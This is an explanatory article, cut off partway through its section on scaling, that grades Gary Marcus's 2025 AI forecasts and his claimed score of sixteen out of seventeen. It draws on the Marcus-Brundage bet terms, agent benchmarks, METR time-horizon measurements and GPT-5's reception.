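# Gary Marcus's scoring of his own AI predictions for 2025

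## What did Gary Marcus predict for 2025?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a prominent critic of how the AI industry builds its systems. Around New Year 2025, he published 25 forecasts about AI for the year in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, and grouped them by how confident he was. In December 2025, he counted 16 of the 17 forecasts in the group he was most confident about as correct. How impressive that score is depends a good deal on what he forecast and how he worded it.

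Marcus had these doubts before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more text. AI companies have improved these models largely by scaling, which means adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Marcus has argued since the late 1990s that neural networks handle cases that resemble their training data better than cases that don't, and in 2022 he predicted that the gains from scaling would start to run out. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) estimated that roughly half a trillion dollars of investment rested on a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed.

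Marcus thinks that LLMs alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he does not think AGI is impossible. Definitions of AGI differ, but it is roughly AI that matches people across intellectual tasks. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or programs. He sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016, according to Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which is critical of his position.

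In the January list, Marcus mentions "yesterday's bet" with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which the two men signed on 30 December 2024. He therefore most likely published the list on 31 December, or on New Year's Day if the bet appeared a day after they signed it.

### The 25 forecasts

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus contrasted his forecasts with Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus placed seventeen predictions under "high confidence", six under "medium confidence" and two under "low confidence, but worth discussing". In the table, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact (Marcus prefers "confabulation"), and an AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

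The high-confidence forecasts, in his order, were these:

| No. | Subject | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI | None in 2025. People will go on weakening the definition, or recast it in financial terms. |
| 2 | Marcus-Brundage tasks | "No single system will solve more than 4" of the ten tasks in the bet by the end of 2025. Zero would not shock him. |
| 3 | Profits | Profits from AI models stay "modest or nonexistent", while chip makers do well. |
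| 4 | Regulation | US consumers still have "very little regulation" to protect them from generative AI. Much of the world looks to Europe. |
| 5 | AI safety institutes | These government bodies offer guidance but have "little legal authority" to stop dangerous models. |
| 6 | Reliability | The lack of it "will continue to haunt generative AI". |
| 7 | Hallucinations | They too "will continue to haunt generative AI". |
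| 8 | Reasoning | The same wording, applied to "reasoning flubs". |
| 9 | Agents | Endless hype all year, but agents stay "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". |
| 10 | Humanoid robots | Much hype, and nothing close to Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. Motor control may impress; awareness of surroundings and flexibility stay poor. |
| 11 | OpenAI's previews | The company keeps showing products "months and perhaps years" before they are solid, affordable and widely available. |
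| 12 | Radiologists | AI replaces "few if any" of them. |
| 13 | Driverless cars | Cars that need no human attention stay in "a modest number of cities", mostly Western and mostly in good weather. |
| 14 | Copyright | Lawsuits over generative AI go on all year. |
| 15 | Power | Consumption rises and remains "a major problem". Few companies are open about their usage. |
| 16 | Jobs | AI replaces "less than 10% of the work force", and "probably less than 5%". |
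| 17 | OpenAI's o3 model | Marcus stands by three predictions he made an hour before the announcement. |

The last entry in the January list contains three forecasts about o3, an OpenAI model that did especially well on mathematics and coding. OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, according to Simon Willison's *Live blog* (2024). Marcus had posted his forecasts shortly before, and he included them in the January list as an image. He reviewed them the day after the livestream in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*. The first was that people would be amazed, and he noted that they were. The second concerned what would happen once people could "dive in", which OpenAI had not yet let the public do. In the third, he expected o3 to be reliable in fields like mathematics and coding, where a developer can generate large numbers of practice problems in advance, but not in open-ended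 fields, where a developer can't. The January list has no rule for grading the entry if one of the three forecasts turned out wrong.

Marcus predicted with medium confidence that a technical moat, meaning know-how that keeps competitors from matching a company's product, would remain "elusive". American and Chinese models would converge, and some European systems would catch up. Few companies and even fewer consumers would adopt o3 widely, because it would cost too much for how robust it was. Companies would keep experimenting with AI, but their use of it in full production would stay "tentative". Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would "continue to have trouble with physics", and neurosymbolic AI would "become much more prominent". He also thought 2025 "could well be the year" in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but he cited the old saying that markets can stay irrational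 for longer than an investor can stay solvent.

Marcus's two low-confidence predictions were a large cyberattack in which generative AI plays "an important causal role" and the continued absence of a "GPT-5 level" model. He defined that level as "a huge, across the board quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus", so a model's name does not determine whether it qualifies. If no such model came, he thought the year might instead bring more models like o1, o3's predecessor. These would be quite good where developers can make high-quality synthetic data, but only a little better elsewhere than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Neither prediction could affect his score, which covers only the high-confidence group.

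### How he worded them

Marcus attached no probabilities to his predictions. "High confidence" might mean 80% or 99%, so nobody can compute a Brier score for the list. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The January list also lacks resolution criteria, the rules set in advance for judging each forecast true or false. Marcus did write that the forecasting site Metaculus was setting up a page for his predictions, starting with the Brundage bet.

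In thirteen of the 25 entries, Marcus's main forecast is that something will, or could, "continue", and nine of those are in the high-confidence group. Several other entries, such as those on AGI, radiologists and safety institutes, also predict continuity without using the word. Someone who expected 2025 to look like 2024 would have agreed with most of the high-confidence group. Some of these forecasts did contradict other people's predictions, though. Musk expected the opposite on AGI, and Marcus aimed the entry on radiologists at what he called the "infamous" 2016 prediction of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

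The vaguer verbs make the predictions hard to grade. If a model in late 2025 hallucinated a tenth as often as its 2024 predecessor, hallucinations would arguably still "haunt" it, since users would still have to check its answers, despite the large improvement. The prediction about agents is also hard to grade because it makes an exception for "very narrow" use cases. Software engineering could count as one of those or as a large part of the economy, so an agent that was dependable only at coding would confirm the prediction on the first reading and weaken it on the second.

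Marcus gave numbers in two of his high-confidence predictions. He predicted that AI would replace less than a tenth of the work force within the year. That is a very generous margin, and he didn't specify a country or a way to distinguish jobs lost to AI from jobs lost for other reasons. He also predicted that AI would complete no more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks, a limit whose meaning depends on the terms of the bet.

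### The Marcus-Brundage bet

Brundage had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, most recently as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, and he expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks, which they took from challenges that Marcus had proposed in earlier essays. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not hinge on advances in hardware. The first four are things they would expect of ordinary adults, the next two call for an expert, and the last four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do:

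1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions of the same kind, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without obvious hallucinations.
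4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up any cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or from exchanges with a non-expert. Joining up existing libraries does not count.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
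8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, again on the same condition.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a symbolic form that software can verify.

The terms of the tenth task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The test would use 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the AI would have to get all 20 right. The test would include only proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics or on a small amount of further reading.

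Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. An ordinary adult or an expert could do only six of them, so he also needs at least two of the last four. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight would be strong evidence of generality. Ten wholly separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is fine. A panel chosen by mutual agreement decides, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if needed. It judges whether each task is feasible at modest cost, so a task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. Marcus and Brundage suggest a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task.

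If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In an ordinary wager at those odds, Brundage should accept only if he puts the chance of eight tasks being completed at 10 in 11 (about 91%) or more. Marcus should accept at any probability below that, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how sure he was. The two added a note to the terms asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.

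In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On related questions, forecasters on the site gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance that it would convert proofs. They evidently expected AI to manage individual tasks but doubted that it would manage eight by the end of 2027.

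The forecast for 2025 looks cautious compared with these terms. Marcus would still have been right if a single system had mastered all four of the ordinary-adult tasks that year. But the judges rule only on the end of 2027, so nobody was appointed to decide how many tasks had been met by the end of 2025, and several tasks depend on subjective words like "engaging" and "cogent".

### His review of earlier forecasts

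Marcus's January list opens with a review of his past predictions, mainly seven forecasts for 2024 that he had summarised in a tweet in March of that year. By his account, 2024 ended with no model that OpenAI thought worthy of the name GPT-5, many models at the level of GPT-4, a price war, and very little lasting advantage for any company over its competitors. Hallucinations had no robust solution, corporate adoption was limited and profits were modest. Marcus judged all seven forecasts "pretty much right on the money", with "a possible asterisk" for OpenAI's o3. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed that verdict.

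He was harder on some of his other forecasts. He claimed partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be seen as the year of AI disillusionment, which he called "overstated but not entirely off the mark." AI-generated misinformation had spread as he had warned, but with smaller effects than he had feared. His suggestion that OpenAI might come to be seen as the WeWork of AI, after the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed, remained unconfirmed. He said he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round and it then raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He again suggested that valuations might fall in 2025, and put that forecast in the medium-confidence group.

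## How did he reach sixteen out of seventeen?

Marcus reviewed his forecasts for 2025 much more briefly than those for 2024. His December post devotes one paragraph to them and the rest to 2026. In that paragraph, he listed about a dozen developments of the year, gave his count of sixteen correct out of seventeen, and linked to the January list. The post was out by 22 December 2025, when the blog entry *6-7 AI Predictions from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025) drew attention to it and wrongly presented the 25 old forecasts as new.

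The text of the post contains no grades for individual predictions. Marcus didn't say there which one he got wrong, and he doesn't appear to have said so elsewhere. Anyone who wants to check the score has to grade the list again.

### What the paragraph covers

Most of the claims in the paragraph correspond to entries in the January list, but not always to entries that count towards the score.

| Claim in December | Closest entry in January | Confidence |
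|---|---|---|
| AGI did not arrive | 1, AGI | High |
| No system solved more than four Marcus-Brundage tasks, "or maybe any" | 2, Marcus-Brundage tasks | High |
| Few AI companies apart from Nvidia make a profit | 3, profits | High |
| LLMs still aren't reliable | 6, reliability | High |
| GPT-5 didn't solve hallucinations | 7, hallucinations | High |
| Agents turned out not to be reliable | 9, agents | High |
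| Nobody has much of a technical moat | Technical moat | Medium |
| Neurosymbolic AI is "starting to rise" | Neurosymbolic AI | Medium |
| GPT-5 was "underwhelming" | No GPT-5-level model | Low |
| OpenAI has lost a lot of its lead | None | – |
| Scaling has reached diminishing returns, and few still expect it to lead to AGI | None | – |

Marcus discussed diminishing returns in the January list, but in his review of past predictions, not among the 25 new ones. The paragraph therefore supports six of the seventeen high-confidence forecasts. It doesn't mention the other eleven, which cover subjects from copyright to driverless cars.

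### Checking the high-confidence forecasts

Marcus's forecast on AGI is easy to grade, at least against Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's prediction as missed. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, called it "mostly false" but added that AI's very uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate.

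Marcus was right about profits too. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known companies that mainly sell AI models, both lost money in 2025, while Nvidia earned almost $32 billion in the three months to October. Google and Microsoft also made large profits, but neither reports what it earns from AI models alone, so the forecast can only really be tested on companies that mainly sell models.

A magazine article from August 2026, summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. The forecast had expired eight months earlier, at the end of 2025, so AI had not replaced them by then either.

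The forecast on jobs was safer still. US unemployment from all causes was about 4.5% at the end of 2025. Even if AI had put all of those people out of work, the share would have been below the 5% that Marcus gave as his probable limit. A commenter on Marcus's list pointed out that losing 5 to 10 percent of jobs in one year would be massive. The forecast also did not measure smaller effects that matter, such as the 19% fall in entry-level employment in AI-affected fields that a Stanford study found, according to AI Forecast Ledger in August 2026.

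On humanoid robots, Marcus cited the journalists Joanna Stern and Marques Brownlee, whose reviews of an early home robot he called "damning". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom he consulted for *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), told him that no humanoid robot in use came anywhere near 1% of a person's productivity. Brooks is not a neutral judge, because he has made the same forecast as Marcus for years. Still, nobody was selling anything like Rosie in 2025.

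Three more predictions came true without much argument. The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and neither gained the power to stop a company from releasing a model. Copyright suits continued, including the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, although Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle one. Data centres used more electricity, and companies disclosed little about their share, though in August Google published an estimate of the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot.

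The forecast about OpenAI's previews is a closer call. The company released o3 in April 2025, about four months after showing it. In July, it announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said that a release was many months away. But it released GPT-5 on the same day it announced that model. Marcus had predicted only that OpenAI would "continue" to preview products early, and the first two cases are enough to support that. A stricter grader might count this forecast as the miss.

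The remaining entries, on reliability, hallucinations, reasoning, agents and o3, concern how well the models worked. Marcus mentioned three of them in his paragraph, so he counted at least those three as correct.

### Forecasts with several parts

Two of the seventeen entries combine a forecast that came true with another that probably didn't.

In the first part of his prediction on regulation, Marcus expected very little protection for consumers in the United States, and the federal government did move in that direction. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI action plan that aimed to remove "bureaucratic red tape" and replace differing state laws with one federal standard, according to a CNN report summarised in *Dr. T's AI brief* (Dr. T, 2025). Congress had passed a law in the spring against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and California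 had passed several AI laws, but "very little" is still a fair description of the country as a whole.

Marcus added that much of the world would "increasingly look to Europe for guidance". The evidence for this is much weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Japan had passed a law in May that imposes no penalties on AI companies. South Korea's new law is closer to the EU's, but its parliament had approved it before Marcus published his list. Some governments still looked to Europe, but it's hard to argue that more did than a year earlier.

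The entry on driverless cars has the same problem. Marcus was right that they would operate in a modest number of cities and that human drivers would remain a large part of the economy. He also wrote that usage would be "mainly in the West", which was doubtful at best. The Chinese company Baidu reported 3.1 million rides with no human driver in the third quarter of 2025, or around 240,000 a week, mostly in China. Waymo, the American leader, had reported about 250,000 a week that spring, but Baidu also has Chinese competitors.

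How much the added detail affects Marcus's score depends on the grading rule. If a forecast has two independent parts, each with a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that both come true is 81%. If a grader requires every part to come true, the added detail makes the forecast harder to get right, and Marcus deserves some credit for the risk. If the grader looks only at the main claim, extra details can't lower his score. Marcus didn't say which rule he used. He would also reach sixteen out of seventeen by giving half a point to each of these two entries and a full point to the other fifteen, but nothing in the post suggests that he graded this way.

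### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

Marcus was almost certainly right that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor also graded the forecast as correct, judging that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading comprehension task, but not four of the ten.

Even a single task can be hard to settle, as the legal one shows. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which the evaluation company Vals AI compared legal AI tools and ChatGPT with human lawyers on legal research, and counted it among the signs that AI was outperforming some professionals. But research is only part of writing a persuasive brief, and the task also forbids invented cases. Lawyer Ex Machina, a newsletter on law and technology, reported that a California attorney who had used ChatGPT accepted a year's stayed suspension and probation for fabricated citations in an appeal brief.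 His case shows what can happen when a lawyer doesn't check the output, but the bet is about what the best system could do with a reasonable budget and some preparation.

Marcus returned to the tasks on 2 September 2026, after Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus wrote that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he didn't go through the tasks one by one.

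By then, that claim was difficult to defend in mathematics. A month earlier, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that an internal version of OpenAI's next major model had found the solutions for less than $2,000 each, and that OpenAI had also published versions in Lean, a language in which software can verify proofs. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

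These results are relevant to two of the tasks. Ten proofs that OpenAI chose itself can't pass the 20-paper test for the tenth task, translating existing proofs, but they make it look attainable within the bet's budget. The ninth task calls for Nobel-calibre discoveries, and solving a problem that specialists had failed to solve for a decade is at least progress towards that. The judges would have to decide whether any of the ten was important enough. Traders on *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, a prediction market based on an earlier version of the tenth task, gave it an 83% chance by the end of 2029. That market requires success on only 75% of the proofs in new papers, but it doesn't limit them to fields with existing formal libraries.

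The creative tasks support Marcus better. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions with gradings by two AI models, considered whether AI could make a good computer game from a one-paragraph prompt. Visual novels advertised as almost entirely AI-made were already on sale, though the forecaster suspected that most had needed more human work than that. The standard of a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired title in the genre was "pretty clearly not met yet". If AI couldn't produce that, it probably couldn't write a Pulitzer-calibre novel or an Oscar-calibre screenplay either.

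So "approximately zero" was arguably too low for September 2026. It has no effect on the forecast for 2025, which allowed for four.

### The eight forecasts outside the score

Marcus took more risk in the six medium-confidence forecasts and the two low-confidence ones, and his results there are more mixed.

Marcus expected a technical moat to remain elusive, and American and Chinese models did converge. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model in the last quarter of 2025 that scored about as well as o3, according to Taylor. That put OpenAI some months ahead, which is not much of a moat. Marcus also expected some European systems to reach "roughly the same place", but models from Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, still trailed the leaders at the end of the year.

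Marcus was probably right that few people would adopt o3, but not for the reason he gave. When OpenAI previewed the model, he cited an estimate that each call might cost $1,000. OpenAI included o3 in its paid subscriptions and in June cut the price for developers by 80%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that before GPT-5 only about 7% of subscribers to the main paid plan used any reasoning model on a given day. Most people seem to have left ChatGPT on its default model. It is less clear how many companies adopted o3.

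Marcus's best evidence that companies remained tentative is an MIT survey from the summer of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the survey's main result as a 95% failure rate for companies' generative AI pilots. The survey counted a pilot as a failure if it had no measurable effect on profit or loss, a demanding test for a project that might be a few months old. Programmers had also adopted AI tools quickly by then, but "tentative" was still a reasonable word for most other uses.

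The forecast on valuations failed. Technology shares did fall after the MIT survey, and Fortune put the S&P 500's loss at $1 trillion, but the index ended its losing streak within days. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later, and Anthropic's roughly tripled between March and September 2025. In a talk that October, Marcus was still arguing that overinflated stocks can stay high for a long time, with Tesla as his example (Zuckerman, 2025). In the December post, he predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", but allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. This new forecast would make little sense if the old one had clearly come true.

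Sora continued to have trouble with physics. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it said the model was much better at obeying physical laws but acknowledged that it still made plenty of mistakes. Lawyer Ex Machina reported that OpenAI later decided to shut down the Sora app.

Whether neurosymbolic AI became "much more prominent" in 2025, as Marcus forecast, depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. He includes language models that write and run a program to work out an answer, which chatbots did more and more that year. But chatbots had also done this in 2023, and few AI companies used the term "neurosymbolic". In December, Marcus said the approach "is starting to rise", a weaker claim than his forecast.

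The large cyberattack arguably happened. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. AI certainly played "an important causal role". Anthropic called the attack large-scale, but only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the attack did far less damage than the worst ones of earlier years.

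Marcus hedged three of these eight forecasts. He wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year valuations fell, that "we may well see" a large cyberattack, and that there "could continue to be" no GPT-5-level model. Read literally, these statements are true whatever happens, so the table below treats them as forecasts that the event would occur. The lenient column counts an entry as correct if its main claim came true, and the strict column only if every part did. The score for the GPT-5 entry is based on Marcus's own description of that model as underwhelming.

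| Forecast | Lenient | Strict | Judgement call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical moat | Right | Wrong | Whether the claim about Europe counts |
| o3 adoption | Right | Wrong | Whether he needed the right reason |
| Production use | Right | Right | How much use is more than "tentative" |
| Valuations | Wrong | Wrong | None, once "could well" counts as a forecast |
| Sora's physics | Right | Right | Little |
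| Neurosymbolic AI | Right | Wrong | Which systems qualify |
| Large cyberattack | Right | Wrong | What counts as large |
| No GPT-5-level model | Right | Right | What the community's consensus was |
| **Total** | **7 of 8** | **3 of 8** | |

If Marcus's count of sixteen stands, he scores 23 out of 25 on the lenient reading, or 92%, close to the 94% he claimed for the high-confidence group alone. The strict reading also denies him credit for the entries on regulation and driverless cars. That leaves him with fifteen of the seventeen, or fourteen if his unnamed miss was neither of those two, and a total of 18 or 17 out of 25, around 70%. Both totals use his own grades for the entries on how well the models worked.

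Under strict scoring, he also did better on the forecasts he was more confident in, although eight entries are too few to establish much.

### His expectations for 2026

The December post contains "six or seven" predictions for 2026, including no AGI in 2026 or 2027, home robots that remain "all demo and very little product", and a growing political backlash against generative AI. In the seventh, Marcus said he didn't expect the others to be as accurate as his predictions for 2025. Many of the 2025 predictions were that things would stay as they were, and such predictions are safest when a field isn't changing much. He thought AI research had been "stagnant (all LLMs all the time)" but had now become more fluid, realistic and open-minded. He called this "a happy reason" to expect more mistakes, because he thought this change would lead to genuine progress if anything did.

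## Was he right about agents, GPT-5, scaling and hallucinations?

Marcus's grades are easiest to dispute on forecasts about how well AI worked. The evidence available at the end of 2025 mostly supports him on agents, GPT-5, hallucinations and reasoning errors, given how he worded the forecasts. It gives less support to his December claim about scaling, which was not among the 25 forecasts.

### Agents

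Marcus forecast with high confidence that agents would stay "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases".

The broadest test of the year supports him. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave six AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The set has 240 projects in 23 categories, each with a written brief, input files and the work a human professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Three evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

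The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. GPT-5 managed 1.7% and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent 1.3%. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos ran eight seconds when the brief called for eight minutes.

This is a severe test because an agent gets no credit for doing most of a project well. It also leaves out back-end programming, some of the work that suited agents best, because evaluators couldn't easily check it in a browser. Still, it covers a much wider range of jobs than most tests of agents, and the agents failed at nearly all of them.

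The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, contrasted the year with Sam Altman's forecast that agents might start to do the work of employees. In one example, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, gives some idea of how often agents failed. The best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. That was fast progress, but an agent with a 72.6% chance of success on each task would complete five in a row only about a fifth of the time, if the tasks were independent.

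Coding agents are the best evidence against Marcus's grade. Newport conceded that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become impressive at multi-step programming problems. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, so a lot of programmers evidently found it worth paying for.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI agents can finish. It introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish faster than people do.

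In December 2025, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). OpenAI's o3, from April, had a horizon of about an hour and a half. The Opus 4.5 estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty.

At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes, against 20 minutes for o3. Agents could sometimes finish much longer tasks than before, but they were only slightly more reliable on short ones. Marcus's forecast was about reliability, so the 80% figure is more relevant, and an agent that fails one time in five still needs supervision. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole instead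 of relying on automatic tests.

Programming is hardly a "very narrow use case", since it is a large profession whose products run much of the economy. The exception in Marcus's forecast therefore doesn't help him much here, and the forecast holds for programming only if coding agents were unreliable too. By the 80% figures, they were, at least without a programmer to check their work. Someone who took "reliable" to mean good enough for professionals to use every day could reasonably mark him wrong about coding. But his forecast was about agents in general, and he was clearly right about most other work.

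Agents improved a great deal in 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in November that Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, more than sixteen times the best result of October 2025. Marcus had told Newport that the language models behind these agents would never be able to deliver what the industry had promised. An agent that fails on more than half of its projects still can't replace an employee, so the new result doesn't refute him, but his "never" looks much riskier than it did in 2025.

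Other evidence from 2026 is better for Marcus. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

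### GPT-5

Marcus forecast with low confidence that 2025 might pass without a "GPT-5 level" model, meaning one that community consensus judged to be a huge advance in every area. In December, he called the actual GPT-5 "underwhelming".

Many people agreed with Marcus when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. On launch day, a fault in the software that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model made the answers worse. Users also protested when OpenAI removed the older GPT-4o, and the company soon restored it for subscribers. Altman admitted that OpenAI had handled the launch badly. These complaints were mostly about the product, so they are weak evidence of how capable the model was.

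GPT-5 also disappointed forecasters who had expected progress to speed up much more than it did. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had still sped up somewhat. Greenblatt found that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

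GPT-5's gain over o3, which had come out less than four months earlier, looks small. LessWrong user tdo (2025) compared METR's results for the two models in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about one and a half times o3's, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 20 for o3.

GPT-5 is a very large improvement over GPT-4. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes when OpenAI released it in 2023. It scored about 39% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and OpenAI reported about 86% for GPT-5. The time horizons exaggerate the difference somewhat. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from five minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than the sixfold increase suggests. But GPT-5's time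 horizon was well beyond thirty minutes, in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

So GPT-5 was a modest step from o3 and a big one from GPT-4. If OpenAI had released nothing in between, people might have seen it as the leap that Marcus described. But his test was community consensus, and there was no consensus that GPT-5 was such a leap. Even some prominent sceptics of rapid change thought people were reading too much into the disappointment. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society only gradually, warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards their view might have misunderstood that view.

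Marcus's definition covered any model, so a competitor could still have proved him wrong after August. METR described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, as a low-risk incremental improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled GPT-5's horizon, but METR measured that mainly on software tasks. By New Year there was no agreement that any model was a huge advance in all areas. His forecast was correct, but that doesn't mean AI had barely improved since GPT-4.

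The next large jump in METR's results came early in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In January she had predicted a record of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Estimates at this length are very uncertain, partly because METR has few tasks that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated times for the rest.

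### Scaling

In December, Marcus wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached "a point of diminishing returns" and that faith in it as a route to AGI had "dissipated". Whether the first claim is true depends on what companies were scaling.

Until about 2024, scaling mostly meant larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They also let models use more computation when answering a question, usually by having them write out a long chain of reasoning first. OpenAI's o1 and o3 depended heavily on both methods.

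Marcus's best case is on pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. It did worse than the company's smaller reasoning models at mathematics and coding, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer API in July. Greenblatt also saw no very large jumps in 2025, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and much more reinforcement learning. But pretraining had not stopped working. When Google released Gemini 3 in November, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining for part of the improvement and said he saw no wall ahead, though he was promoting his own company's model.

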